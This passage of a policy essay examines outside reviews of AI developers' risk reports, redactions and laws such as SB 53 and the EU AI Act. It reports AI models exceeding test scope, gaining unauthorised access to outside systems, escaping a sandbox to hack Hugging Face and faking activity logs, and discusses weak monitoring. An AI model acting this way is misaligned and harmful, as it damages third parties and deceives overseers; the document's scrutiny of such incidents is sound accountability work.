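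In May, METR was much more critical. Anthropic argued in its report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and relied partly on the internal survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research considerably before automating it fully. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

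In both cases, METR published two reviews, one of the report as METR first received it and one of a version with Anthropic's changes. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is the updated review from May. METR recommended that readers use the original reviews, and expected Anthropic to change the public reports to match the later versions. Publishing both reviews is good practice. If METR had reviewed only the corrected text, readers would have learned that the report was sound but not that it had needed correcting.

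METR's agreement in March and May also depended partly on the model being public. By March, customers had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and METR said it would otherwise have been less confident. Outsiders don't have that kind of evidence for a model that stays inside the company. Anthropic's August report covers one such model, Model 2, which the company has no plans to release.

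In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also "low", mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight.

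That version contained examples that Anthropic had removed from the public one. The examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably, and couldn't have known this without the review.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments.

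### More access, less published evidence

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and could publish its conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic could still require the team to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

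Anthropic used that authority heavily the following month. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

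The public therefore saw all of METR's reasoning in October, when METR had seen relatively little. In November METR had seen far more, but the public saw much less of its reasoning. The November judgement was probably better informed, but readers have to take more of it on trust. METR's interpretation also matters, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR doesn't deserve this trust because it lacks independence, staff and authority. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also revoke METR's access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,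 compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

METR's record partly addresses the complaint about independence, since an evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have written the May or October reviews. It doesn't address the complaint about authority, because METR can criticise a report but can't make Anthropic act on the criticism.

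This kind of review is also rare. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of risk reports, all concerning Anthropic. It also lists other work with OpenAI, such as a test of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of risks from AI agents used inside companies. Each could withdraw or redact information. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

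### When a published claim turned out to be wrong or incomplete

METR's reviews produced the clearest examples. Besides the survey error, METR found a problem with how Anthropic described the effect of AI on its own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but it also wrote, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

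METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording, "less than two", concealed how close the estimate was to two, since it would also have been true of 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models covered by the Risk Report might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

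Preparing records for outsiders led to another correction. On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then extended the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

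The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model that METR reviewed in March. METR couldn't have taken it into account, because Anthropic didn't yet know about it. An outside reviewer who relies on the company's records will miss whatever the company has overlooked.

A government body has also found things that the public couldn't. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off, and published its findings on 4 August 2026. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day as a further independent report, so readers could compare the two accounts. The institute's findings gave the public information about the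 model that hadn't come from its developer, though they didn't directly contradict a published test result.

These examples concern Anthropic more than other companies because Anthropic lets outsiders see more. They don't show that its reports are the least accurate, since few people have been able to check the internal records of Mistral AI or xAI for similar errors.

### Did governments receive the fuller information?

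No public record shows whether any Seoul signatory has given its home government the fuller, confidential account of its safety measures that the commitments call for. Some may have done so without announcing it.

The British institute's work shows that at least one government body received more access than ordinary customers did. But a tester with access to a model may not see the company's records, and so can find out what Mythos 5 does with its safeguards off without learning how Anthropic decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.

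Chi Onwurah, the British MP who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI on 4 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the letter, published by the House of Commons as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements apply to such incidents and whether the companies' voluntary commitments are still sufficient.

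On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic to request the unredacted version of METR's assessment of the company's research. Anthropic refused on 4 December. Replying for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, including that its models were improving at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025, but that the omitted material was too commercially sensitive to share, even with the committee. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

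Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day. Byrne accepted the case for keeping commercial secrets from the public, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

The refusal probably doesn't break the Seoul commitments. A British parliamentary committee isn't Anthropic's home government, and Anthropic can decide that the committee isn't a trusted actor either. But a confidential channel would be useful for a document like METR's report, because Anthropic says the findings are serious and the people trying to scrutinise them can't see most of the key evidence.

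### Who should decide what stays secret?

Companies have good reasons to withhold some information, such as instructions for making a pathogen or details of how they protect their model weights. They can usually leave this out and still publish most of the rest.

Trade secrets are harder to judge. Anthropic cites information about computing power and training as examples of what it can't share publicly. Its argument in the METR case is partly about safety, because Amodei has called for AI development to slow down and a method that speeds up research at one company could speed it up at others. That concern is reasonable, but the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which reason decided any particular case.

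Under the commitments, each company decides for itself what is too sensitive to publish. That is a poor arrangement even if everyone is honest, because the people deciding work for the company that a disclosure might embarrass. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar point about the public August report, whose readers have to presume that Anthropic didn't leave out the worst. The August report also includes Claude's review of Anthropic's misalignment risk assessment, but this isn't an outside check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

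A company can open its reports to outside checks without publishing everything. Cotra accepts redactions for trade secrets but wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions and judge the evaluator's work. A company could also give an outside body the complete text and let it decide which passages are too dangerous or too valuable to publish. Under METR's current terms, Anthropic still decides what to redact, though METR can tell readers when a redaction matters.

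## What did later laws require that the promises did not?

Later laws took much of their content from the voluntary promises and added deadlines, penalties and requirements to report to government. Companies still choose most of their own tests and thresholds. California has come closest to turning the promises into law, while the European Union requires companies to give its regulator a good deal of information that the public doesn't see.

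### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Legislators thought promises were not enough. They wrote in the law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

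SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Most of the required subjects match the Seoul commitments, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and the use of outside assessors. The Seoul text left "severe risks" undefined, but SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A large developer therefore couldn't satisfy the law with a framework that covered only malware and discrimination.

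SB 53 omits the most demanding Seoul promise, which was not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company can't keep below its threshold. A company that writes such a promise into its framework must follow it, but may also remove it. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. On a literal reading, a company could change a rule, release a model under the new version and explain the change four weeks later.

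The law is stricter about late model reports. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Google's defence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an "experimental" release might still be arguable, because giving outsiders a model primarily to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. But Google would struggle to show that this was the main purpose of opening a model to all its free users.

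The 10²⁶ figure also leaves less room to argue about which models are at the frontier. A developer can't exempt a model that exceeds it by pointing to a stronger one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. However, outsiders usually can't check whether a model exceeds the figure, because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used. The legislature anticipated this and told the state's technology department to consider, in its yearly advice on the definitions, whether people outside a company can verify who is covered.

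Every report must give the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, along with basic facts such as its release date and languages. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

SB 53 standardises only the headings of company reports, not the details of how a company tested, although legislators called for "standardized" reporting. A company could summarise its results by writing that the model did not reach its threshold, and readers would be no better able to compare two companies than before.

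### What California receives in private

None of the voluntary texts required a report on Norvale 5, the invented model that only its developer's staff use. If Norvale were a large developer, SB 53 would require its framework to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight. Norvale would also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chose.

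Legislators removed these internal assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis of late amendments. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the state portal where developers file the summaries. Companies and members of the public can also use the portal to report critical safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

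Under SB 53, a company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. None of the voluntary texts required either step. The company still makes the first decision about what to remove.

### False statements and penalties

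SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. These rules cover blog posts and interviews as well as formal reports, and the voluntary texts contain nothing similar. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.

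Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut that maximum from $10 million. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, and a negligible share for Google. A court's finding that a company had lied about safety would probably damage it more than the fine.

Making a framework binding also gives a company a reason to write it loosely, because a company that says only that it "may" do something can hardly break the law by not doing it. SB 53 requires companies to describe their approach to each subject but sets no minimum standard, so it doesn't prevent this.

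The California law also does not require an outside audit. An earlier draft, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for providers of general-purpose models, with additional duties for models that pose systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet those duties, which apply whether or not a company signs the Code. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

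That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for a company-wide safety framework and a report on each model, as the voluntary commitments did. But signatories give both documents mainly to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The model report, which covers how the company identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks, is due before the model goes on the market, according to the law firm BCLP.

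The public gets less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of the two documents only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A company could therefore comply by giving the AI Office a long report and publishing a short summary. Under the White House commitments, by contrast, the only report due was the public one.

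Mistral AI never published the framework it promised at Seoul, but it signed the Code in 2025. If any of its models poses systemic risk under the Act, the AI Office should have a framework from Mistral that the public hasn't seen.

The Act requires one public disclosure that none of the promises included. Providers must publish a summary of the content they used to train each general-purpose model, following a template from the AI Office.

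According to BCLP, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Under the Act, it can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, which gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, the two most prominent models with overdue reports in 2025, two extra years.

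### New York and South Korea

New York's RAISE Act will require little public disclosure beyond what California already requires, because its final version closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

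New York's RAISE Act requires developers to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The main addition is a new office in the state's financial regulator. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), this office can make detailed rules, so it could in principle require the common format that California left out. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts.

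South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI. Developers of models above a computing threshold must also manage safety risks and submit the results to the science ministry, but they don't have to publish them. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government said it would impose no fines for at least a year. Of the four laws, South Korea's is the least useful to an outside reader, although the country co-hosted the summit where companies promised public frameworks.

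### Laws and promises side by side

| Text | Content | Recipient | Deadline | Update | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Report on each significant new model | Public | None | None | None |
| Hiroshima | Transparency reports and governance policies | Public; authorities "as appropriate" | None | Keep reports up to date | None |
| Seoul | Safety framework | Public; trusted actors for sensitive details | February 2025 | Publish changes, with reasons | None |
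| SB 53 | Framework; model reports; summaries on internal use | Public; state emergency office for internal use | Model report by deployment | Review framework yearly; publish changes within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU Act and Code | Framework; model reports; training summary | AI Office; public mainly in summary | Model report before market placement | Review framework yearly | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
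| RAISE Act | Framework; disclosures; incident reports | Public; office in the financial regulator | Duties start January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Korean Act | Results of safety work; notices to users | Science ministry; users | In force since January 2026 | Left to ministry rules | Up to 30 million won |

The requirements for what frameworks and model reports must contain, shown in the first column, mostly repeat the Seoul and White House texts. Most of what legislators added is in the remaining columns and in the rules on redactions, false statements and models used only inside a company.

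The White House signatories intended their promises to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. For severe risks, that has arguably happened. SB 53 requires companies to publish the safety results that many signatories didn't publish voluntarily, and it sets a deadline.

Later laws haven't replaced the White House promise for the rest of the report. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish a model's limitations or discuss its effects on bias and fairness. The EU requires documentation of limitations, but only for regulators and businesses that build on the model. Many signatories probably fall outside California's law, since companies such as Adobe and Palantir are unlikely to have trained a model with 10²⁶ calculations. The White House promise is still their main commitment to report publicly on new models, so under its own terms it should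 still apply.

### Could federal law remove the state rules?

The state laws are still vulnerable to federal action. On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order didn't repeal any state law, and Hochul signed the final RAISE Act three months later.

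Congress could go further by requiring outside audits, which California did not. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft from June 2026 that would override state rules for three years. In return, the draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The audits would help the public only if the findings were published. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

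SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. After the November elections, Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to survive but thought a federal standard had become possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

### Have the laws changed what companies disclose?

Companies had to publish less new material than the length of SB 53 suggests, because existing system cards count. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the law in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it dropped the policy's promise to pause, though it was unclear whether California could have enforced that promise. xAI began publishing model cards regularly with Grok 4 in August 2025, before SB 53 had passed, so the law's passage did not start the practice.

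Seven months after SB 53 took effect, the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with" the law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The first prominent allegation of a breach concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have applied them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

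OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. It also admitted it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

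OpenAI may have meant what it says it meant. But it wrote the ambiguous rule, and it chose to interpret it in the report that accompanied the release, using a less demanding reading that allowed the release to go ahead. If that reading materially changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the amended framework and a justification. If it didn't, a company can decide what its own binding rules mean in a system card. The Attorney General's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. The complaint at least shows that OpenAI risked more under the law than under the Seoul commitments, where the same argument could have caused it only some embarrassment.

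In a more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the attack itself. A deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law's reporting requirement mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm.

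KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also points to an exclusion for safety evaluations. The statute's exclusion is fairly narrow, applying to a model that deceives its developer during a test designed to bring out deception, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Mission Local reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds like the deception the law describes. But the deception must also materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, so it would be easy to conclude that no report is due.

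Even a reportable incident might not become public. The report goes to the state in confidence, and the office will publish only anonymous, combined information about the incidents it reviews. Its first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the company wanted developers to monitor models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. In September, OpenAI backed bills to create a framework for independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

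California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

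Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. The public learned of the 80 incidents from an investigation and a lawsuit, eleven months after an AI transparency law took effect.
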